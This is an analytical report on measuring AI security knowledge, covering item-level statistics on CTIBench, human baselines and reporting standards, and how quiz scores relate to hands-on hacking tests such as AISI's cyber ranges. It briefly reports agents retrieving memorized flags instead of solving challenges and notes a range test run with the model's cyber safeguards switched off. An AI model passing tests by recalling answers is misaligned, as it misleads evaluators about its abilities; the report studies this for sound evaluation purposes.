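Each of the 5,483 items has one of these four values or none. An item that no model solved could be slightly too hard for the models or impossible, and the data don't show which. Bayesian methods produce a difficulty estimate for such items, but it depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The estimates are so uncertain that the 95% intervals overlap even for an item with one correct model answer and an item with four.

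Discrimination is no easier to estimate. With thousands of items, a model's score on the rest of the test nearly equals its total score, so an item's discrimination depends only on which of the five models answered it correctly. The value is +0.62 if only GPT-4 Turbo did and −0.79 if only Llama 3 8B did.

One published sample item with that negative value describes a flaw in CrateDB, a database program, that let logged-in attackers import the contents of any file into a table. The keyed answer is CWE-22, which covers weaknesses that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. Only Llama 3 8B, the weakest model, gave that answer. The other four each named a different weakness, and Llama 3 70B's answer, CWE-73, covers the closely related problem of outsiders controlling a file name or path. The description leaves out how attackers specified the file, so a specialist should check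 whether it justifies only one answer.

But −0.79 is weak evidence that anything is wrong. If correct answers were unrelated to ability, one in five of the items that only one model solved would have exactly this value. Even the most favorable pattern, in which the three best models are right and the two weakest are wrong, would occur by chance in one in ten of the items that three models solved, so no single CTIBench item can show statistically significant discrimination.

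The models' wrong answers can be more useful. One item asks which strategy "aims to create an allowlist for valid input," and all five models chose "Use canonicalized data." The key is "Assume all input is malicious," which is hard to justify unless the reader remembers that the CWE catalog uses that phrase to introduce its advice to accept only input known to be good. A search for negative discrimination would miss this item because no model got it right.

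Another item that no model solved asks for the ATT&CK number of System Information Discovery. The right answer, T1426, comes from the catalog for mobile devices, and the number for corporate networks, T1082, isn't among the options. The models chose three different wrong options, as they might if they were guessing, so the item is probably just obscure. There is more reason to recheck the answer key when all the models choose the same wrong option.

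The matrix is much better for measuring models than for measuring items. Each model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Gemini 1.5 is clearly significant. Averages over large groups of items are also fairly precise. For example, researchers could compare the severity items with the multiple-choice ones, or take the items that only one model answered correctly and find the share answered by the weakest model. If that share is close to a fifth, most of these lone correct answers were probably luck.

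### How many models, and how different

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, almost as many as CTIBench, but uses 192 models. The larger number of models reduces the standard error for an item of medium difficulty from about 0.9 to 0.14. With estimates this precise, the researchers could build three 25-item tests that measure the same three abilities as the full set.

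Most studies have far fewer models. Sun and colleagues used 12 for most of their 25 benchmarks and concluded from the leave-one-out check that this was enough for stable difficulty estimates. They chose models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters to cover a wide range of ability, and ran each one up to 32 times per item. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models, but they wanted to find individual faulty items, whereas Sun and colleagues wanted to know how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark. An item's discrimination must be beyond about ±0.58 to differ significantly from zero with 12 models, compared with ±0.24 with 70.

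Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add independent test takers. They recommend also using the probability a model assigns to the right option, where it is available, because this contains more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. Closely related models are a problem too, because the usual standard errors assume that test takers are independent. Two of CTIBench's five models belong to the Llama 3 family.

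The range of ability matters because a model's answer to an item that is far too easy for it gives little information about the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is three units above an item's difficulty answers correctly 95% of the time, and it takes five or six such models to get as much information about the item as from one model whose ability matches its difficulty. For this reason, Zhou, Huang and colleagues added four weaker models to eight strong ones when they analyzed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2026).

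Zhou and colleagues also tested how stable their estimates were by refitting the model to random subsets of the items. Difficulties from the subsets correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set, and discriminations at 0.74 to 0.82. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so this doesn't show that other models would produce similar estimates. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives better evidence on this, from 122 models and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. Its estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable when the researchers resampled the models or left out all the models from one developer.

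That stability may not last, because items become too easy as models improve, as many in MMLU-Pro have. Zhou and colleagues report that the hardest items in their 11 benchmarks rarely have a difficulty above 1, while the best models' abilities are well above 3. This gap probably overstates how easy the items are, because their IRT model also lets an item have a maximum success rate below 100%. If strong models fail an item, the fit can attribute this to a low maximum instead of high difficulty. Still, as items become too easy, benchmark builders have to keep old or small models in the sample to measure difficulty, and the results then describe what is hard for weak models.

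No one seems to have published an item response theory (IRT) analysis of language models' answers on a security knowledge benchmark. General studies of MMLU may include its 100 computer security questions, and CyberCertBench sorted questions by average model accuracy, but neither is a full analysis of a security test. The nearest example is *CWE-bench* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to AI agents' results on 250 hands-on security tasks, with four attempts per agent at each task. The strongest group of agents had a 77% chance of completing a task of median difficulty, and the weakest group had a 42% chance. The best agent had less than a 50% chance on each of 66 tasks, so the benchmark can still measure improvement in the best agents.

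### Are questions that are hard for models also hard for people?

All of these estimates describe difficulty for models. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that difficulty estimated from AI agents' results may also reflect how feasible a task is, how strict the grading is, and how familiar the material is. In one CTIBench severity item, Llama 3 8B got seven of the eight parts of the rating right but received no credit. A human analyst might make the same mistake, or might find that part obvious.

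Several studies have compared models with people directly, mostly using school and general exams. Some had models answer the questions, and others asked models to predict how hard people would find them:

| Study | Method | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Säuberli and colleagues | 18 models answered school and English exam questions | 0.32 to 0.56 on the best set |
| Park and colleagues (2024) | 65 models answered, and a Rasch model estimated difficulty | 0.35 |
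| Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* | Ten models rated 1,031 Brazilian exam questions | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Wang, Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 sorted 217 college admission questions into three levels | 0.60 |

If both sets of difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that when one of two questions is harder for models, it is also harder for people about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.56, this rises to 69%. Model-based difficulty is therefore slightly to moderately informative about a group of questions, but a poor guide to any single question.

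Pooling answers from different models may help. Liu and colleagues, as summarized by Brant and colleagues, found that difficulties estimated from a varied group of models correlated highly with those estimated from people. Park and colleagues' result, reported in a review by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, shows that a large group of models doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Liu and colleagues used algebra questions, so results may differ for other subjects.

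In the college admission study, GPT-5 labeled 57% of the hard questions easy and the rest medium. GPT-5.4 labeled 5% of the hard questions hard, while the older GPT-4.1 labeled 43% of them hard in its best setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on about 1,000 questions whose difficulty was known from human data, reached a correlation of 0.63, slightly better than GPT-4.1.

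Brant and colleagues could use difficulty estimates from a national exam that millions of students take each year. All ten models underestimated the difficulty of its questions, and OpenAI's o3 did so by about three points on a ten-point scale. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects the average but leaves the order of the questions unchanged. Llama 3 had the smallest typical error, mainly because its ratings were near the middle of the scale. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true difficulties, and giving every question the average difficulty would have produced an even smaller error.

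Another approach is to have a model play many different people. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) created 1,300 simulated adults to match the South Korean population, asked them to rate their digital skills, and compared the results with a survey of 6,245 real adults. Both groups found scanning for malware the hardest of the seven computer tasks. But real people chose the lowest rating in 21.5% of their answers about computer tasks, compared with 0.2% for the simulated people. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than a primary education, 86% gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer task, while none of their simulated counterparts did. These were self-ratings rather than test answers, but a pilot of a security test on such simulated people would probably also lack beginners.

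Models also tend to make different mistakes from people. Säuberli and colleagues compared how often people chose each wrong option with the probability that models assigned to it. Only a few very large models, on one set of English questions, matched people's choices significantly better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally tempting. A builder therefore can't replace a pilot like the CCI's with models to find out which distractors will mislead people.

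### How far the school results carry over to security

People and models may agree less about which questions are hard on security knowledge tests than on school exams. Säuberli and colleagues found the highest correlations on reading comprehension, where people and models work from the same passage. Agreement was less consistent on history questions, which depend more on memory. Most security benchmarks also test memory, and some ask for catalog numbers or exact commands, which are probably much easier for models to recall than for people. Agreement might be better on SECURE's true/false set, which comes with the vulnerability records needed to answer it.

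The evidence from cyber security is limited and mixed so far. On CyberMetric, two questions were among the hardest for both people and models, but in the RSAC quiz people and models did worst in different categories.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people and AI agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges. A logic challenge was slightly harder for human teams than a cryptography challenge (about 44% solved it, compared with 51%) but easier for agents (about 92%, compared with 75%). Agents did worse than people on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code and often requires a long series of steps with special tools. They did best when they could solve a challenge by writing and running code. These are practical tasks, though, and a multiple-choice question about reverse engineering might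 be easy for the same agents.

A direct test on security knowledge may not require new participants. Tihanyi and colleagues have 28 people's answers to CyberMetric's 80 questions, and CyberCertBench ran 45 models on the same questions. The two teams could compare these results question by question. If the correlation were 0.35, its 95% interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.53, which is wide but would rule out both no relationship and close agreement. The teams would probably need to add weaker models, because even the lowest-scoring of the 45 got 84% of the questions right, leaving few wrong answers to compare.

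## Reporting rules and stronger designs for comparing models with people

Tihanyi and colleagues collected each volunteer's answers, so models and people can be compared question by question on CyberMetric. Most human baselines are reported in less detail. Often it isn't clear how the researchers recruited participants or what the participants could look up. A reporting standard from chemical and biological safety lists what a baseline should disclose.

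### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which AI developers describe their tests of a new model. A report can earn one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Three of them apply if people took the test:

- Participants: how many there were, their qualifications, and how the researchers recruited them. For experts, the report must name their field and give their education or experience.
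- Scores: a summary such as the mean, a measure of its uncertainty, and any differences between the people's test and the model's.
- Conditions: how much time people had, what they could consult, what motivated them, and how long they spent on a typical question.

The paper illustrates these criteria with an invented study in which fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. They have up to eight hours, can use the internet but not AI tools, and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. A real study like this could cost $24,000 before bonuses and still have a margin of error of about 10 points.

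If no one took the test, the report must explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a threshold set by a panel of experts. One acceptable reason is that weaker models already score far above experts, so testing people would reveal little. In security, a developer could misuse this exemption by citing an earlier lead over a small or hurried group of people as a reason never to test a better group.

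McCaslin and colleagues wrote that extending STREAM to cyber security would be fairly straightforward, but no such version appears to exist. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares three developers' reports with STREAM, still described the standard as limited to chemistry and biology. However, STREAM's criteria for human baselines don't depend on those subjects, so they also work for security tests.

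### The security studies compared with the standard

This table applies the criteria to the six human studies and to CyberCertBench's substitute for a human study. "Not given" means the published account doesn't appear to include the detail.

| Study | People and background | Recruitment | Human score | Differences from the models' test | Time and aids | Motivation and time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
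| CyberMetric | 30, of whom 28 counted; years in security and degrees | Social networks and direct approaches | Every person's score; no interval | Same 80 questions | No outside help; time limit not given | Volunteers; typical time given |
| SECURE | 14; students or professionals, range of experience | Not given | Averages; spread not given | 75 questions instead of 2,502; selection not given | Not given | Average time given; motivation not given |
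| Automotive study | 17; sector and self-rated expertise | Not given | Mean and standard deviation | Same 25 questions | Not given | Not given |
| CTFKnow | 5; "undergraduate-level" players | Invitation | Averages; spread not given | A sample of the questions; different graders | 120 minutes; aids not given | Not given |
| AICrypto, multiple choice | 3; PhD students in cryptography | Co-authors of the paper | Best score; average only implied | Same 135 questions; calculator for people only | Up to 12 hours; textbook and calculator | Not given |
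| RSAC quiz | 279; individual backgrounds not given | Conference attendees who chose to play | Average failure rates; spread not given | About nine questions each, in categories they chose | Time limit on each question; aids not given | Competitive game; time spent not given |
| CyberCertBench | No people | Not applicable | Assumed pass mark of 80%; source not given | Mark not set for these questions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

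None of the studies gives a confidence interval for its human score, but readers can calculate one for the automotive study from its standard deviation and number of respondents. CyberMetric provides more detail by listing individual scores, which readers can use to correct its published average.

The biggest gaps in reporting concern test conditions and respondents' motivation, which papers could describe in a few sentences. In the automotive study, for example, readers can't tell whether respondents answered from memory. If they could consult the Auto-ISAC matrix, their 65% average would be much weaker evidence of what they knew, and the models' lead would be more impressive.

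A well-reported baseline can still be a poor one. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if the test it describes is badly flawed. STREAM also sets no minimum number of participants, so a study of three people could get full marks if it described them well. AICrypto reports much about its test conditions, but its three test takers had also reviewed the questions.

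### The critique of "superhuman" language scores

Similar problems arose earlier in tests of reading and language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined two well-known sets of tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The paper argues that this was not good evidence of superhuman ability, because the comparisons limited people's scores and helped the systems. Today's models are far stronger, but most of the paper's criticisms concern how researchers measured people.

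Several of the faults also appear in the security studies. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the systems' questions, and for one task the sample was about 3% of the test, the same share as in SECURE. CTFKnow and the RSAC quiz also gave people fewer questions than models, but CyberMetric, AICrypto's multiple-choice test and the automotive study did not.

Pay is another recurring problem. Crowd workers earned $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task and $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. None of the security studies appears to have paid people for correct answers.

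Wrong answer keys affected both fields. In one SuperGLUE question about what causes changes in an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so no amount of knowledge would help a person get both right. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the questions in CyberMetric's 10,000-question set still have faults, although their experts checked all 80 questions that people answered.

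In the language tests, a system could sometimes get credit for matching a faulty answer key. Developers trained many of the leading systems on examples from the same source as the test, so the systems could learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers. The security studies mostly tested general-purpose models without training them on a matching set of questions. These models may have had other advantages, such as seeing public questions in training or helping to screen the answer keys.

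The security studies also describe their participants better than many language benchmarks did. Declerck and colleagues found that reports on language benchmarks often omitted the number of participants or their backgrounds. Every security study in the table gives the number, and all but RSAC give at least some information about individual backgrounds.

The language tests favored people more than the security studies did. For six SuperGLUE tasks, workers practiced on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. The researchers then combined five people's answers by majority vote, which can score higher than the average member. The security studies used individual or average scores, and none reports a practice round. The same lead over a human baseline would therefore be a stronger result for a model on the language tests.

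Declerck and colleagues also ask for each person's answer to each question, which STREAM doesn't require. Other researchers could use these answers to calculate the majority vote, compare specialists with everyone else, or find questions that misled the best performers.

### Matching experts to questions

The mixed panels in SECURE and the automotive study answered many questions outside their specialties. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *SciPredict*. They collected 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, divided them into 33 subfields, and gave people questions from subfields that matched their expertise.

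The experts answered correctly about 20% of the time, while the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. The paper describes the experts in percentages and does not state how many there were. The smallest group that fits all the percentages is 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates.

The paper matched people to questions only loosely. It lists zoology as a specialty of some people who answered quantum physics questions, and software engineering as a specialty of some who answered immunology questions, though some of them may have had a second specialty that it doesn't list. A security study that used labels as broad as "network security" could also match people to questions outside their expertise, since an expert on wireless networks may know little about a particular company's firewalls.

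Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how feasible they rated the question. The average scores were similar, but the experts were much better at judging which of their answers to trust. SECURE also collected people's confidence, so it could report their accuracy at each confidence level.

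Matching makes the arithmetic less straightforward, because different people answer different questions. Suppose half of a test is about cryptography and half about cloud security:

| | Cryptography | Cloud security | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in that field | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Model | 55% | 85% | 70% |

In an invented panel of ten specialists from two fields, eight are cryptographers, who had the harder questions. Because of this imbalance, a model that is five points behind the specialists in both fields appears to be four points ahead overall. To avoid this, researchers should score the model on exactly the questions each specialist answered, and then average the differences.

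SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave biologists questions tailored to their expertise from its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites SecureBio as reporting that a score of 31% is above the median for these experts. Beam, the new language model described in the report, scored 61%. Differences between the questions probably can't explain a 30-point gap, but the report rightly notes that the human figure doesn't come from the complete test.

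The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes a result on the Virology Capabilities Test, which virology experts wrote and reviewed. Beam answered only the 107 text questions because the other 172 require images, so a human score on all 279 would be a poor comparison for Beam's result, even if each expert had answered only questions in their own specialty.

### Paying experts to prepare

Matching doesn't help if the experts are out of practice or have little reason to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) addressed both problems in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models plan AI experiments. They recruited 24 researchers with experience related to the eight tasks, and at least two attempted each task. Before starting, each expert received a general description of the problem and was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, which they had to summarize in writing. The best human attempt on each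 task became the baseline.

People and models had the same computing budget and worked through the same AI coding assistant, but people couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), needing less than half as much computing time to reach a comparable result.

Using the best attempt prevents one careless person from lowering the baseline, but it makes the result depend on how many people try. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. Given the spread of scores among CyberMetric's experienced volunteers, those gaps would be 6, 9 and 16 percentage points. A report that compares a model with the best person should therefore state how many people took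 part.

TasteVal compares the models' average over six runs with the best human attempt. This standard is demanding for the models, so it makes Opus 5.5's lead more convincing. The lead doesn't show that the model would beat the best researcher in the field, because the baseline for each task comes from only a few people.

Expert time made the study expensive. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. A security quiz would cost much less. At the same hourly rate, paying 24 people to each prepare for eight hours and spend two hours on the test would cost about $29,000.

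Preparation would change what a quiz measures, however. An analyst who spends a day with the ATT&CK catalog will recall more of its entries, but that doesn't make them a better analyst. Researchers could still give preparation time to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' scores, which would show how much of the models' lead comes from facts that a professional could quickly relearn.

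### Which people should a model be compared with?

Researchers disagree about who belongs in a human baseline, largely because they want to answer different questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. McCaslin and colleagues argue that experts will often be the most informative comparison for chemical and biological risks. Declerck and colleagues point out that in chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, machines had to compete against the best people available.

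**Average adults.** A sample of the general public shows whether a model knows more about security than most people do. This comparison is reasonable in a study of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues would report the share of people the model outscores. They prefer this to a comparison with the top scorer because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Participants are easy to find, but a representative sample is still expensive, and a claim about nearly everyone needs a large one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of adults could beat a model, researchers would need to test about 300 people and find that none of them beat it.

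The result of comparing models with beginners on security knowledge would probably be predictable. CyberMetric's beginners averaged less than 50%, and most current models score above 90%. Beginners are more relevant in a study of misuse, where the concern is that a model could help someone without training carry out an attack. Such a study should let the beginners use the internet, since a real attacker could.

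Testing a sample of working security practitioners shows how a model compares with a typical professional. If their scores varied as much as those of CyberMetric's experienced volunteers, about 50 people would be enough to estimate the average score on a fixed set of questions with a margin of error of plus or minus three points. At $119 an hour per person, a one-hour test would cost about $6,000.

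Getting a random sample is harder. Researchers could start from a certifier's membership list, but at the 1% response rate that the CATS team got from strangers, they would have to write to 5,000 people to recruit 50. Those who replied might enjoy quizzes more than most practitioners do. Researchers would also have to decide whether auditors, managers and salespeople count as practitioners. Even in a perfect sample, people would be answering mostly outside their own specialties.

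Comparing a model with specialists, each tested in their own field, shows whether it knows as much as the person one would consult about a problem. Such specialists best fit the usual meaning of "expert", but researchers have to recruit enough of them in every field. For a test like RSAC's, with 21 categories of about 30 questions each, ten specialists per category would mean 210 people. An hour of each person's time would cost about $25,000 in total, and finding them could take months.

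Supporters of a mixed panel can reply that this hides one of a model's main strengths, its ability to answer questions in all 21 fields. That strength is real, but few employers expect it of one person. A company that needs a cryptographer and a cloud engineer hires two people or asks a consultant. Specialists are therefore the better comparison for depth of knowledge, while practitioners who answer the whole test are better for breadth.

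Comparing a model with a team of specialists who can discuss their answers and look things up shows whether the model knows more than a well-equipped organization could find out. This comparison is the most demanding and the closest to how people handle difficult problems at work, but it is also slow. If three people spend ten minutes together on each of 80 questions, they need 40 hours of paid time, or about $4,800, to produce one team score. Ten teams would cost about $48,000.

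Rules for using references are also difficult to set. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, so a team with ordinary web access may get help from a model. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same access to tools. But if both can search, the test measures both what they know and how well they find and use information. Researchers could report scores with and without references to separate the two.

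One study could cover both practitioners and specialists. Each participant would answer 20 questions from the whole field and 30 from their own specialty, without knowing which were which. The general questions would show how a model compares with a typical professional, and the specialized ones how it compares with someone who knows the subject well. Adding the 20 general questions would lengthen each test by about 20 minutes, which would cost much less than recruiting a second group.

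## Whether question scores carry over to security work

A human baseline on a quiz, however well designed, compares only what models and people know. Security work also involves choosing tools, carrying out a plan and noticing when it has gone wrong, and a model could be bad at all three even if it beat every expert on the questions.

### Theoretical, practical and applied knowledge

An influential version of this objection comes from a 2024 white paper by OpenAI and the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. At the time, one early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common penetration testing exam. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, the white paper recommends testing models on the same three kinds of knowledge as a human operator:

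- Theoretical knowledge is foundational, textbook information.
- Practical knowledge means solving self-contained security problems.
- Applied knowledge means achieving broader goals in open-ended situations.

In the RSAC example of the stolen session token, knowing what a session token does is theoretical knowledge, and finding the stolen session in a log is practical knowledge. An analyst needs applied knowledge when a company only suspects a break-in and wants to know what happened, how to stop it and which systems it can safely leave running.

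Nearly all the multiple-choice questions in CyberMetric and CyberCertBench test theoretical knowledge. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test practical rather than applied knowledge, because someone has already defined the problem. Cyber ranges, which simulate company networks, come closer to testing applied knowledge.

Jeff Gennari, who co-wrote the white paper, adds that attacking a system is very different from examining a log file, so each task needs its own test. A good score on one practical task is therefore limited evidence of skill at another.

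### What CAIBench measured

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, gave some of the same models both knowledge questions and hands-on tasks. The knowledge part consists of SecEval, two parts of CTIBench and the first 4,500 questions of CyberMetric. The hands-on part includes 23 basic capture-the-flag challenges (Base), a harder set called Cybench, and ten cyber ranges. Four models have scores on all the question sets and at least two of these hands-on tests:

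| Model | Knowledge, average of four scores | Base | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78.8% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 77.0% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 45% | 10% | Not given |

Alias0 and alias1 are the researchers' own models.

The paper's headline comparison is between about 70% success on knowledge questions and 20–40% in attack-and-defense exercises. The second figure is the share of machines on which a model beat its opponent, not the share of tasks it solved. In these exercises, two models received identical vulnerable machines and had 20 minutes to attack each other's while protecting their own. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two of the ten machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two.

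A win rate depends on the opponent. Two flawless models would tie on every machine and win 0%, as might two hopeless ones. The match records are better evidence of weakness because they show few successful attacks and many breakdowns in the services the models were supposed to protect.

### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

The gap between a model's knowledge and practical scores depends on which tests one compares, even when both scores are shares of tasks solved. In one paper, GPT-5 scored 87% on the CyberMetric knowledge test and 28% on the practical Cybench test, a gap of 59 points. In the same paper, it scored 61% on CTIBench's knowledge task of matching vulnerabilities to catalog entries and 60% on the cyber ranges, a gap of one point.

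Scores depend partly on how hard the builders made each test. Alias1's scores on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges differ by 36 points, although both sets are hands-on. Guessing can also add as many as 25 points to a score on a four-option test, but almost nothing on a challenge with a hidden flag.

Testing people on both the questions and the challenges would help explain GPT-5's 59-point gap. If experienced analysts also averaged 87% on the questions and 28% on the challenges, the gap would reflect the tests' difficulty rather than a weakness peculiar to the model. People's scores can also drop when the format changes. CTFKnow's players, for example, scored about 30 points lower when they had to write their answers.

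*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of 920 tasks in which agents succeeded 82.3% of the time when they only had to repair a flaw. On the same underlying material, success fell to 7.6% when they also had to find the flaw and demonstrate it. The drop suggests that success at one step of a job is a poor guide to success at the whole job, at least for the agents in that study.

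### Comparing ranks instead

A rank correlation avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. If knowledge carries over, the models that do best on questions should also tend to do best on hands-on tasks, however hard the two tests are. For n models without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/(n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. In CAIBench, alias0 ranks first on knowledge and third on Cybench, alias1 second and first, GPT-5 third and second, and Qwen3 fourth on both. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is

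1 − 6 × 6/(4 × 15) = 0.4

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) allows the same calculation for four open models. Its knowledge test is part of WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge. These are the correlations for both studies, with tied models sharing a rank:

| Study | Hands-on test | Models | Rank correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIBench | Base | 4 | 0.95 |
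| CAIBench | Cybench | 4 | 0.40 |
| CAIBench | Cyber ranges | 3 | −1.00 |
| Meta | Cybench | 4 | −0.95 |
| Meta | Practice machines, average steps completed | 4 | 0.80 |
| Meta | Exploiting flaws in compiled programs | 4 | −0.45 |

The results are inconsistent, as one would expect from so few models. Four models ranked at random would match the question ranking perfectly or reverse it perfectly one time in twelve, so no result here could be statistically significant. The differences behind the ranks are also small. In Meta's study, Llama 4 Maverick came first on the questions and last on Cybench, but it solved seven of the 40 challenges and the best model solved eleven.

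Results on Meta's practice machines also depend heavily on how they are scored. The models received detailed information about each machine, and when they failed a step, they were given the correct result and moved on to the next. They completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none broke into any machine completely.

These tables therefore can't settle whether knowledge scores predict practical ability. CyberCertBench already has question scores for 45 models, and the same models could be run on hands-on tasks. With 45 models, a rank correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of scores would have a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.89.

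Even a correlation that high could partly reflect general ability, because the 45 models range from ones that fit on a phone to the leading models of 2025, and larger models do better at almost everything. Comparing models of similar general ability is more useful, but the questions may not separate those models well. The five models with CyberMetric scores in CAIBench all got between 87% and 89%.

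### Hands-on results in late 2026

CAIBench's hands-on scores are from 2025 and badly out of date for attack tasks. In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. It solved one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. It also succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in a separate set, each of which AISI estimated would take a human expert at least eight hours. However, the two ranges were small networks without active defenses, and the model started with access to them.

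AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

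Thesis9 also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate on this range could still be as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level, and the runs can't show how often it would get into other networks.

Still, models' practical ability has improved enormously since 2025, and a knowledge quiz could hardly have measured the change. GPT-5 had already answered 78 of the 80 CyberMetric questions correctly, so a later model could gain at most two. Models with near-perfect scores could therefore differ greatly in practical ability.

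Models still fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes a study by Tarun Koyalwar in which models tried to break into 54 web applications. The models often identified the right weakness but then sent a malformed request or went back to attacking the wrong machine. Even so, the open models together solved 52 of the targets and the closed models 48.

Some failures also disappear when a model gets more support. When Ji and colleagues gave models reference material on demand and an easier environment with specialized tools, the number of challenges solved in one set of 100 rose from 39 to 73. The models and their scores on closed-book questions had not changed.

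The evidence on defensive work is less favorable to models. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) asked five models to find the traces of an attack in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, without hints. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. The paper contrasts this with models' strong results on security questions. All five models predate the ones that solved Zero Energy, so the result may no longer hold for the best models.

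High hands-on scores can also mislead, because a model that has seen the solutions can recall them instead of working them out. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a study that found 71 cases in which agents retrieved a flag from their training data instead of solving the challenge. Excluding those cases lowered the average success rate by 29%. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), some models scored well on a public set of security investigations even without tools. The paper recommends checking for memorized answers before treating such scores as evidence of skill.

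### What a low score can show

Knowledge questions are cheaper and more precise than hands-on tests, and anyone with the answer key can repeat them. GPT-5's 87% on 4,500 CyberMetric questions has a 95% margin of error of about one point, while the 95% interval for its 60% on ten cyber ranges runs from 31% to 83%. Questions can also help explain why a model failed a practical task by showing whether it lacked the necessary facts or knew them and made a mistake elsewhere.

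They are often better at ruling ability out than at confirming it. Suppose 100 models take a quiz and then attempt a job that requires the same knowledge. Fifty know the material, and 20 of those can do the job. Of the 50 that don't know it, only one can. If the quiz sorts them perfectly, the results are:

| Quiz result | Models | Can do the job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 20 | 40% |
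| Fail | 50 | 1 | 2% |

A model that fails the quiz almost certainly can't do the job, but most of the models that pass can't do it either. Now suppose that 20 of the knowledgeable models fail the quiz for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, and that they are as good at the job as the other knowledgeable models. Eight of the 20 can do the job, so nine of the 70 models that fail are capable, or 13%, which makes a low score much weaker evidence that a model can't do the job.

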